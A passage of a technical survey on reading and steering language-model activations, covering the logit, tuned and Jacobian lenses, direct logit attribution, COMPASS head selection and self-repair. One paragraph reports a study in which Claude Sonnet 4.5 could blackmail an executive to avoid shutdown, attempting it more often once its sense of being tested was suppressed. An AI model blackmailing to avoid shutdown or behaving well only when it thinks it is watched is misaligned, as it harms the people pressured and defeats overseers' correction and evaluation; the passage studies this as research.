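The logit lens assumes that every layer represents information in the same coordinates as the last one. Coordinates often stay similar because components only add to the residual stream, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this. Belrose and colleagues compared how hidden states vary at each layer of Pythia 12B and found that the patterns of variation were less alike the further apart two layers were. In many models, the pattern also changed sharply at the final layer.

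The normalisation also causes problems, because N is normally applied to states that every layer has contributed to. If the later layers add a vector whose average is far from zero, an early state lacks that vector, and the lens applies N to a state unlike its usual input.

At some layers, hidden states can also contain a few very large numbers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation from there on. Suppose the state (8, 6) had a third number, 100, in a position where every token's vector has a 0. Scaling the state to length 5 would shrink the first two numbers to about 0.4 and 0.3, and the lens would give "the" and "Paris" almost the same probability.

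The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but on a sample text in GPT-Neo 2.7B it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token at more than half of the layers was often the input token. Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens systematically favours some tokens over others. At most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. The average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

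### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a correction. It adjusts the hidden state before decoding it:

tuned lens(h) = W_U N(Ah + b)

The matrix A changes the coordinates, and the vector b approximates the average contribution of the later layers. Each layer has its own A and b. Training adjusts them to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final predictions, which requires text but no labels. To read a steering direction d, one would use W_U A d, since b is the same with and without steering.

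The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens in every model family tested, and with much less bias. The directions in the hidden states that most affected the tuned lens's predictions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's own output when removed, which suggests that the lens relies on information the model uses.

But a lens that predicts the output well can hide the steps that lead to it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They numbered its layers from 0 to 100. On a question that required the model to think of Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. The logit lens showed "Mars", but below layer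 58 it gave fragments such as "vah".

In the early layers, the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from b, which is the same for every input. A lens can therefore predict the output better while giving less information about the hidden state it is applied to. When steering, researchers often want to change the intermediate step.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures what a change to a hidden state does to the output. Take a hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and the last hidden state at the same or a later position t′. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each number in the last state changes with each number in the earlier one. The J-lens uses its average:

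J_ℓ = average of ∂h_last,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over many prompts, all positions t in them, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The lens then replaces the later layers with this matrix:

J-lens(h) = W_U N(J_ℓ h)

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

Multiplying W_U by J_ℓ gives one row per vocabulary token, and each row is a direction at layer ℓ. If w is a token's vector in W_U, its J-lens direction is

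v = J_ℓᵀ w

To first order, this is the direction that most increases the token's score, on average, at the current and later positions. A researcher can therefore get a steering direction for any single-token word without collecting examples of it.

In the three-token example, suppose that J at layer 10 has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). Adding (1, 0) at this layer then changes the last hidden state by (1, 2), because later components raise the second number when the first increases. The logit lens leaves out this effect and gives (1, 0) scores of 1 for "the", 0.5 for "London" and 0 for "Paris". The J-lens includes it and gives scores of 1, 1.5 and 2, so "Paris" ranks first. The steering direction for "Paris" is (0, 1) with the logit lens and (2, 1) with the J-lens.

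Computing J takes one backward pass per prompt for each number in the hidden state, and each pass covers all layers. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, but the J-lens beat the other two lenses with only ten prompts. They tested all three lenses on six kinds of prompt in which the model has to work out a known word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found that word most reliably on all six. Its word lists were noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they showed the next output token instead.

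Averaging removes effects that are specific to one context. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across later positions and contexts. Tests on open models supported this. Averaging also gives a word the same direction at a given layer in every prompt, even when its meaning differs between prompts.

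### Steering and swapping along J-lens directions

The simplest experiment adds v to the hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues told a Claude model that they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. They added the direction for a word such as "lightning" while the model processed the question. They tested 100 concepts, and the model named the planted concept in most trials. It did not output the word earlier in its reply, so the direction made the word available without forcing the model to say it.

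Most of their experiments swapped two concepts instead. They measured how much of the hidden state lies along the directions for the old and new words, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the state alone. For example, if the directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and the state has 3 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant", it has 0.5 along "spider" and 3 along "ant" after the swap. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

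On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step like this one, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the direction for "spider" is unlikely to have worked only because it contained some of the answer "8".

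One swap can change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They tended to fail when the original hidden state had only a small component along the old word's direction, which a researcher can check before intervening.

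Gurnee and colleagues also asked how much of an ordinary concept vector matters for such effects. They built concept vectors from averages of hidden states, much like a difference of means. They then approximated each vector by a positive combination of 16 or 25 J-lens directions and swapped concepts along this part or along the remainder:

| Swapped along | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
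|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions of the words | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector made of J-lens directions | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |

The part made of J-lens directions accounted for about 6–7% of the vector's variance in the naming task and 10–15% in the two-step task. So most of a difference-of-means vector may contribute little to changing what a model says about a concept. The rest could still matter for other behaviour, since both tasks test the kind of effect the J-lens is built to find.

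Some behaviour does not respond to these directions. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. A direction that changes what a model says about a trait may therefore not change whether the model shows that trait.

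In a more realistic test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from the model's hidden states. The share of replies that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. But removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write those words. A model that has not written "this is a test" may act differently for that reason alone, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of an unspoken belief.

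### Replications on open models

Outside reviewers reproduced several of the work's results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts to estimate J. They judged the J-lens better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. They also expected errors in its directions to do more harm in steering than in reading, because steering adds the error to the model along with the concept.

An attempt to replicate the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. The test compared how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would predict next. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. At early layers it typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1st and 43rd. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens ranked the token higher than the logit lens did at only one of 23 layers, by one rank. Estimating J from more text did not help.

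Gurnee and colleagues' results partly explain this. On Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, which they consider desirable because the lens is meant to find concepts that the model has not yet expressed. But this does not fully explain the replication's results, since the J-lens also did worse there at predicting tokens one to five places further on. GPT-2 is an unusually favourable case for the logit lens, and small models may need an adjusted J. In GPT-2 medium, adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J improved the J-lens's next-token predictions at every layer, and at layer 12 made them slightly better than the logit lens's. None of these tests on GPT-2 involved steering.

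Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, steered open models with J-lens directions. They found that different models arrange these directions in similar patterns, so a rotation fitted on some words can map the directions for other words from one model to another. Between language models, such a rotation kept 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map. They also took the direction for "elephant" minus "dog" from Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, and added it to Qwen3-VL-2B's representation of a photo of a dog. Qwen3-VL-2B then reported seeing an elephant.

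### Which lens to steer with

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes J-lens directions as useful for intervention and the other two lenses as mainly decoding tools. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found that the choice of lens depends on what the intervention is for. They built a viewer for reading and editing the hidden state at any layer and position, and tested it on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B.

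They used prompts with five worked examples and then a new question, such as "Q: France / A:". In one experiment, they pushed the hidden state at the last position towards another answer, such as "Tokyo", using a vector with the same norm as that state. In the other, they replaced "France" with "Japan" at the position of "France" and left the model to compute the capital. For comparison, they copied the whole hidden state from a prompt about Japan.

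| Task | First layer where a logit-lens push works for at least 90% of items | Same for a J-lens push | J-lens swap, best layer | Copying the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 7 | 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | 6 | 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Antonyms | 7 | 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 8 | 27 | 1% | 88% |

The logit-lens direction was much better than the J-lens direction for setting the next word. The residual stream carries it to the output almost unchanged. The J-lens direction was better for changing a fact that later positions use. At the layers where J-lens swaps worked best on the two factual tasks, logit-lens swaps succeeded only 2% and 16% of the time. The two directions for the same word are nearly perpendicular at layer 8, with a cosine of 0.06, and more closely aligned at layer 33, with a cosine of 0.79 (1 means identical).

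Swapping in another hidden state at the country's position changed the answer up to layer 21 but not from layer 22 onward, because by then the information had reached the last position. Zahedi and colleagues call this point the handoff.

The antonym and translation swaps failed even though copying the whole state worked, so the state contained the word, but not along its J-lens direction. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging. A country's name means much the same thing in every context, and the J-lens ranks it first or second at its own position from layer 1. Many ordinary words have several senses ("flat" has 24 in the dictionary they used), and words with more senses ranked lower. At layer 4, the J-lens ranked the antonym and translation words only about 200th at their own positions. For many of them, the J-lens finds the word only after the handoff, too late for a swap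 to work.

A word that the lens ranks highly may play no part in the answer, so the lens can suggest where to steer, but only an intervention shows whether the model uses the word there. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the J-lens shows "Texas" both at "Dallas" and, from layer 23, at the last position. Over 40 pairs of such questions, swapping the state at the city's position gave the new state's capital 92% of the time, while swapping it at the last position did so at most 8% of the time. In the Dallas example, the last-position swap made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento".

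Both lenses are also limited to concepts with a one-token name, which many traits and behaviours lack. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives directions for concepts with longer names from the J-lens and tests them by swapping concepts in five models. Replacing one concept with another gave a clean swap in 15.7% to 59.0% of trials, depending on the model. Adding the new concept without removing the old one, which is closest to ordinary steering, gave a clean swap in 6.8% to 54.9%. Removing the old concept without adding the new one almost never worked.

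## How direct logit attribution scores components and steering directions

The logit lens shows at which layer an answer appears, but not which component produced it. Direct logit attribution divides a logit, or a logit difference, among the components that added to the last hidden state. Before running the steered model, researchers can apply the same calculation to a steering direction to estimate how far it would move the output.

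### Splitting a logit difference

Because the last hidden state is a sum, the logits split into one contribution per component if the scaling factor in the final normalisation stays constant. Many current models divide the hidden state by its root mean square, rms(h), and multiply each number by a learned weight γ. With rms(h) kept at its value from the finished run, a component with output c contributes

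attribution(c) = (w_A − w_B) · (γ ⊙ c) / rms(h_last)

to the logit difference between tokens A and B, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives the same formula for the logit of a single token.

Suppose again that hidden states have two numbers, that normalisation scales every state to length 5, and that w_A − w_B = (1, −1). The embedding is (1, 1), and four components write to the stream:

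| Component | Output | Output · (1, −1) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (4, 1) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Head 2 | (0, 2) | −2 | −1 |
| MLP 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| MLP 2 | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |

The embedding and the outputs add up to (8, 6), which has length 10, so normalisation halves each of them. The embedding contributes 0, and the four attributions add up to 1. This matches the logit difference of the normalised state (4, 3), which is 4 − 3 = 1.

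Head 1 shifts the logit difference towards A, and head 2 shifts it towards B. MLP 1 raises both logits equally, so it has no direct effect on the difference, but it may have an indirect effect by changing MLP 2's input.

A head's contribution can be split further, because its output is a sum over the positions it attends to. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this to measure how much each part of a prompt contributes to the next token through each head. An MLP's output is likewise a sum over its neurons.

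Probabilities do not split this way, as *IG-Lens* (2026) points out, because the softmax is not linear.

Holding the normalisation fixed also makes the attribution inexact. If we remove head 1's output from the last hidden state and normalise again, (4, 5) becomes about (3.12, 3.90), and the logit difference falls from 1 to −0.78. The true direct effect of head 1 is therefore 1.78, while the attribution is 1.5. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured this error for every head in the smallest GPT-2 model in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), using the logit of the correct next token. On average, the attribution differed from the direct effect by about 49% of the effect's typical size. The error was zero in a version of the model they had retrained to work without normalisation.

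### How attribution relates to the logit lens

The change in the logit lens reading across a layer usually differs from that layer's attribution, because the lens divides each hidden state by that state's own size, while attribution divides every layer's output by the number used in the final normalisation. If the lens used that number too, the two values would be equal, since each layer adds its output to the hidden state. Before MLP 2 in the example, the state is (6, 5), and the lens gives a logit difference of 0.64. After MLP 2 it gives 1. The change is 0.36, while the attribution of MLP 2 is 0.5.

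Applying the logit lens to a component's output instead of a hidden state gives that component's attribution to every token in the vocabulary. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, analyzed components this way and checked the results against interventions.

Hanna and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model puts most of its probability on endings above 32. They multiplied the outputs of individual heads and MLPs by the unembedding, leaving out the final normalisation. MLPs 9 and 10 promoted the years after the start year, and MLP 11 promoted roughly the first 50 of those years.

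Hanna and colleagues used path patching to check that leaving out the normalisation had not misled them. They changed the start year to one ending in "01", but let the change reach the output only through the direct path from the neurons they were testing. They did this for the three most important neurons in MLP 10, and for the top ten as a group. The patched paths and the lens readings showed the same pattern of promoted and demoted years, differing only in magnitude. They add that patching direct paths also reproduces their readings of whole heads and MLPs.

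Both methods measure direct effects, so their agreement means that the missing normalisation did not distort the pattern. Neither method measures the effect a component has through later components. Patching MLP 8's direct path lowered the model's performance by 14%, while patching its paths through later MLPs lowered it by 39%. For MLP 10, the drops were 56% and 16%. Several attention heads most strongly promoted the start year itself, which is a wrong answer. They seem to pass the year to the MLPs, which then promote the later years. Direct attribution alone would make these heads appear to work against the behaviour they support.

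### From attribution to a place to steer

The simplest way to use attribution for steering is to rank components by their contribution to a logit difference that represents the behaviour. *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (2025) ranked attention heads in Gemma-2 this way to find which ones made the model continue a phrase beginning with "with" as an instrument or as an attribute. *LocUS* (2026) uses a related test for concepts that no single pair of words can represent, selecting heads whose outputs align with a subspace built from many tokens related to the concept.

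Attribution can also be the first step in a longer search. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied how Gemma 2B chooses between verb forms such as "has" and "have". MLPs made most of the direct contribution, especially the one in layer 13, where a single neuron accounted for most of the effect. This neuron promoted plural verbs when its activation was positive and singular verbs when it was negative.

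Ferrando and Costa-jussà then used activation patching to find the source of the neuron's input, and identified one attention head in the same layer. The head's output raised the neuron's activation for plural subjects and lowered it for singular ones, and a single direction in that output separated the two. They found this direction using English sentences. Adding it to the head's output in Spanish sentences made the model predict plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. They therefore steered at a head that supplied information to the components with the largest attributions, rather than at those components themselves.

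### Choosing heads with a probe

In the earlier paper *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) chose attention heads without considering the model's output. They wanted LLaMA-7B to repeat fewer common misconceptions, so they paired each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which are written to invite false answers, with true and false answers. For each head, they trained a linear probe to tell from the head's activation whether the answer was true. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, while many others did no better than chance.

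They selected the K heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each head's activation a by

a ← a + ασθ

at every generated token. Here θ is a direction of length 1 that points from false to true answers, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α is the strength. Scaling by σ makes a given α comparable between heads. They settled on K = 48 of the model's 1,024 heads.

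Inference-time intervention (ITI) raised LLaMA-7B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5% to 42.3% when θ was the difference of means. The score reached only 34.8% with the probe's direction and 31.2% with a random direction. Shifting all the heads, instead of only the chosen ones, gave 35.4%. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, ITI raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

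But as with layers, the heads where a probe is most accurate need not be the best ones to steer, because the model may not use the information the probe finds there.

### COMPASS

*COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) keeps ITI's way of shifting heads but replaces the probe with a form of direct logit attribution. The goal is for models to reason through maths problems even when prompted to answer directly. The method has five steps.

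1. Run the model on training problems with a prompt that asks for a direct answer. Record every head's activation at the last token of the prompt, and grade the answers.
2. For each head, take the difference between its mean activation before correct answers and before incorrect ones, and scale it to length 1. This is the head's correctness direction θ. Multiply it by σ, as in ITI, and by the head's output matrix W_O to get δ = W_O σθ, the vector that steering the head at α = 1 would add to the residual stream.
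3. Count how often each token comes first in correct answers and in incorrect ones. The difference between these two sets of frequencies is Δp. Correct answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", and incorrect ones with a dollar sign.
4. Compute the target direction u = W_Uᵀ Δp. This is a sum of the tokens' vectors in W_U, each weighted by its entry in Δp.
5. Give each head the score s = ⟨u, δ⟩, the dot product of u and δ, and steer the K heads with the highest scores. They used K = 8.

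If Δp were 1 for token A, −1 for token B and 0 for all others, u would be w_A − w_B. The score would then be the attribution formula without the normalisation, applied to the vector that steering adds rather than to the head's usual output.

For example, suppose that "To" has the vector (1, 0) in W_U and the dollar sign has (0, 1). Correct answers begin with "To" 70% of the time and with a dollar sign 30% of the time, compared with 20% and 80% for incorrect answers. Then Δp is 0.5 for "To" and −0.5 for the dollar sign, and u = (0.5, −0.5). A head with δ = (3, 1) scores 1, and one with δ = (2, 4) scores −1. Steering the second head would favour the dollar sign, even if a probe could detect correctness there accurately.

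Dutta and colleagues found that the score ranks heads reliably within a layer but not across layers. They therefore added up the positive scores in each layer and considered only a band of layers near the end of the model where the totals were high. They chose the exact band and the steering strength using 300 separate problems.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH-500, a harder set. The ITI column gives results for the same number of heads, also steered with the difference of means but chosen by probe accuracy.

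| Model and benchmark | No steering | ITI | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B, GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B, MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 79.8 |

Llama's 83.7% on GSM8K is close to the 83.4% it gets when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. A stronger competing method, which steers every layer with the difference between step-by-step and direct prompts, tied with COMPASS for Qwen3 on MATH-500 and beat it for Gemma on a third benchmark, 85.6% to 79.3%.

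The comparison with ITI does not isolate the effect of the score, because COMPASS also restricts the heads to late layers and ITI does not. A better test kept the layers and the strength fixed and varied only the heads or the direction. On MATH-500, Llama got 40.8% without steering, 45.0% with the chosen heads, 41.1% with random heads from the same layers, and 39.7% with the chosen heads but a random direction. Choosing heads by score therefore improved on random heads by only about four points here, and in other experiments random heads have steered as well as chosen ones.

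Other ablations had larger effects. On GSM8K, steering only Llama's highest-scoring head raised accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, more than half the gain from steering eight heads. Reversing the direction at all eight heads lowered accuracy to 46.8%.

### Whether a direct score is causal

Dutta and colleagues call the heads they select causal, meaning that changing the heads' activations changes the answer, and the ablations support this for the selected heads. But the score itself is calculated from stored activations, answer counts and the model's weights, without any intervention. It predicts only the part of an intervention's effect that reaches the output directly.

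*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists three things that such a score leaves out. The first is the final normalisation, which changes the size of the scores but not the ranking of heads at a given token. The second is later attention, which can amplify a head's contribution, cancel it or reverse its sign. The third is the later MLPs, which may turn an output that looks irrelevant into one that favours the answer, an effect that no linear reading can recover.

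These omissions matter more for early layers, which have more components after them. In the model that *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examined, the later half of the layers had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 highest-scoring components had nearly the same effect in either half, changing 32% of predictions when the components came from the later half and 29% when they came from the earlier half.

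COMPASS has the same weakness. Its layer totals stay near zero for the first two thirds of the model and rise sharply at the end. We would expect this pattern from a direct score wherever the useful layers are. Dutta and colleagues tested bands of layers on separate problems, but this does not correct for the weakness, because every band ran to the last layer and began no earlier than the rise. In their reported comparison, the best band was the last layer alone for Llama and the last two layers for Qwen3. The results show that COMPASS finds useful heads in late layers, but not that late layers are the best place to steer.

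### Directions from answer tokens

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, tried to include indirect effects without running interventions. They hypothesize that an answer token, processed on its own, activates the same components that would produce it as an answer.

To study how a model chooses between "Paris" and "Rome", they run it on each word alone and subtract the two last-layer hidden states. The result, Δr, takes the place of w_A − w_B. They then run two prompts, one about France and one about Italy, and measure how each component's output differs between them. If this difference is Δo, the component's direct score is

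S = Δo · Δr / ‖Δr‖

These scores add up to the total difference along Δr, as in ordinary attribution. To cover indirect effects, the method works backwards from the last layer and passes a share of each component's score to the earlier components that supplied its input.

They tested whether the highest-scoring connections could reproduce the full model's behaviour on three tasks, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, their method scored between 0.01 and 0.13, while a leading gradient-based method scored between 0.00 and 0.05. Their method considers only the last token position and ignores normalisation, which may explain part of the gap.

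Saurez and colleagues took steering directions from instructions such as "Answer with joy" and applied them at 25 heads in Llama 3.2 1B. A classifier recognised the intended emotion in 69.8% of steered replies, against 53.1% when the instruction was in the prompt instead. Steering did much better than prompting for joy, sadness and surprise, but worse for disgust and for anger (24.5% against 55.1%). Steering towards disgust lowered factual accuracy to 78%, and some replies garbled names, such as "Albert Sissoar" for Einstein. Because the comparison is with prompting, it does not show whether choosing these 25 heads mattered.

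### Splitting the effect of a steering vector

The attribution formula gives the direct effect of a steering vector d when d replaces c. The rest of the vector's effect comes from changes in the attributions of later components.

In the four-component example, suppose we add (1, 0) just before MLP 2. If we keep the normalisation fixed, this directly raises the logit difference by 0.5. But if MLP 2 responds by writing (2, 3) instead of (2, 1), its attribution falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The logit difference then falls by 0.5 overall, so the model favours A less even though the vector's direct effect favours A.

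Attention heads are easier to analyse than MLPs. If we ignore normalisation and changes in where a head attends, adding d at every position adds a fixed vector to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to 1. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses this idea to split refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B into one part per head, and reads each part with the logit lens. For some heads but not others, vectors from three different methods gave similar words. Some heads also appeared to represent the opposite of the intended concept, which suggests that parts of a steering vector can work against each other.

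*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed study of vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct answers, but they trained only one vector at one layer and left the model's weights unchanged. They measured accuracy as the average over six maths benchmarks.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector raised accuracy from 14.3% to 29.4%. No component comes after it, so its whole effect is direct. The logit lens gave "To" as the vector's top token, and steering raised the probability of "To" mainly at the first token of the reply. When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt without steering, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The vector mostly worked by making the model start with a word that leads into a derivation.

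COMPASS also favours "To" and steers the last layers, so starting each answer with "To" might achieve much of its gain too. Its ablations vary the layers, the heads and the direction but do not include this control.

The vector at the second-to-last layer reached 36.9%. To find out how, Sinii and colleagues added it at different points in the final layer:

- When they added it after the whole layer, so that only its direct effect remained, it worked about as well as the last-layer vector.
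- When they added it after the attention sublayer but before the MLP, it kept more than half of its gain.
- When they also added it to the input from which one particular head computes the information it copies, it recovered the rest. This has the same effect as adding a fixed vector just before the MLP, because that head's attention weights sum to 1.

The vector therefore works partly through its direct effect and partly through the last MLP, and its effect barely depends on where the model attends. Besides "To", it promoted words such as "calculations" over "solution", as well as symbols that begin a new line or a comment in Python code.

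The results for Llama 3.1 8B were weaker. Its last-layer vector aligned only slightly with "Step" and "final". When the model always chose its most probable token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than adding the vector. The second-to-last layer's vector kept about 70% of its gain when it skipped attention, and no single head accounted for the rest.

Vectors at earlier layers often worked even better. In the Qwen model, those at layers 14 and 16, counting from 0, reached about 40%, close to the 42.9% from training a vector at every layer. Vectors at different earlier layers changed the last hidden state in similar ways, with cosines of at least 0.75 between the changes. These changes had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the change from the last-layer vector. So the most effective single vectors relied on many later components that a direct score leaves out, and did not work mainly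 by favouring an opening word.

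## Why attribution and causal tracing rank components differently

Direct logit attribution and causal tracing often rank components differently because only causal tracing includes a component's effects through later components. A steering vector also passes through later components, so this difference matters when choosing where to add one.

### Direct and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define two effects of replacing a component's output:

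- The total effect is the change in a logit when all later components are free to respond.
- The direct effect is the change in that logit when every other component keeps its original output.

Attribution gives a component's direct effect compared with the case where the component writes nothing, apart from the error caused by fixing the normalisation. Patching a component gives its total effect.

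In a toy model with three components and no normalisation, the hidden state (a, b) starts at (0, 0), and the final value of b is the logit difference between two answers.

- Component 1 writes (s, 0), where s is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B.
- Component 2 writes (0, 2a).
- Component 3 writes (0, 2a − b).

On prompt A, component 1 changes the state to (1, 0) and component 2 changes it to (1, 2). Component 3 then writes nothing, because b already equals 2a. The logit difference is 2. On prompt B, the state becomes (−1, 0) and then (−1, −2), so the logit difference is −2.

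We now patch outputs from A into B, one component at a time. Patching component 1 sets a to 1, so component 2 writes 2 and the logit difference recovers fully to 2. Patching component 2 changes the state to (−1, 2), but component 3 then writes −2 − 2 = −4, which returns the logit difference to −2. Patching component 3 changes nothing, because it writes 0 on both prompts.

| | Attribution on A | Recovery when patched into B | Recovery without component 3 |
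|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Component 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Component 3 | 0 | 0 | – |

Attribution ranks component 2 first, while patching ranks component 1 first. Both rankings are correct, because attribution measures only direct effects and patching also includes effects through later components. Component 1 has no direct effect, but it determines what component 2 writes. Patching component 2 has a direct effect of 4, but component 3 cancels it.

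After component 1, the logit lens gives 0 on both prompts because b is still 0. But adding 2 along a there in B changes a from −1 to 1, and the logit difference becomes 2. Adding any amount along b has no effect, because component 3 removes it. After component 3, adding 4 along b changes the answer, while adding along a has no effect.

Without component 3, attribution still gives component 1 a score of 0 and component 2 a score of 2, but patching component 2 now recovers the answer too. Adding 4 along b after component 1 also recovers the answer, although adding 2 along a has the same effect with a vector half as long. Component 3 therefore explains why the two methods disagree about component 2. They disagree about component 1 with or without component 3, because component 1 affects the answer only through a later component.

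### Self-repair

Component 3 shows an extreme case of self-repair, in which later components make up for a change to an earlier one. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts. They calculated each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token, then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the total effect.

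*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of replacing a layer's output was smaller than its direct effect. The total effect was expected to be at least as large, since replacing an output might also disrupt later components. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer than it had before. The paper calls this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs normally lower the logit of the top token, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was replaced. For the middle layers, the two responses together reversed about 70% of the drop in the logit.

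Attribution can reveal one of these responses in advance, because the late MLPs already contribute negatively to the answer in an ordinary run. But a component that responds only when something else changes, like component 3, may have an attribution of zero.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

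self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and replacing its output lowers the logit by 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but its size varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens it exceeded the head's contribution, so replacing the head's output raised the correct token's logit.

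Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. A head that favours the correct token often points in a similar direction to the rest of the hidden state, so removing its output makes the state shorter. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which increases every remaining contribution. If S is the number it divides by before the change and S′ the number after, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

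If the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that the normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This compensation can happen even in the last layer, where no other component is left to change its output.

Individual MLP neurons account for some of the rest. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, a single neuron often made up for at least 10% of a late head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts, so switching off a fixed set of them before tracing would not reliably prevent it.

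Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of giving the model activations it would never produce itself. They also think partial repair does limited damage to a search for important components, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. It does more damage when components are borderline or when their exact ranking matters.

### When later layers cancel a steering vector

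These experiments replaced outputs, but later layers can also counteract a vector added for steering. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rate short stories from 0 to 10 on how happy, sad or frightening they were. They trained linear probes to predict the ratings from the model's activations, then used the happiness probe's weights as a steering direction.

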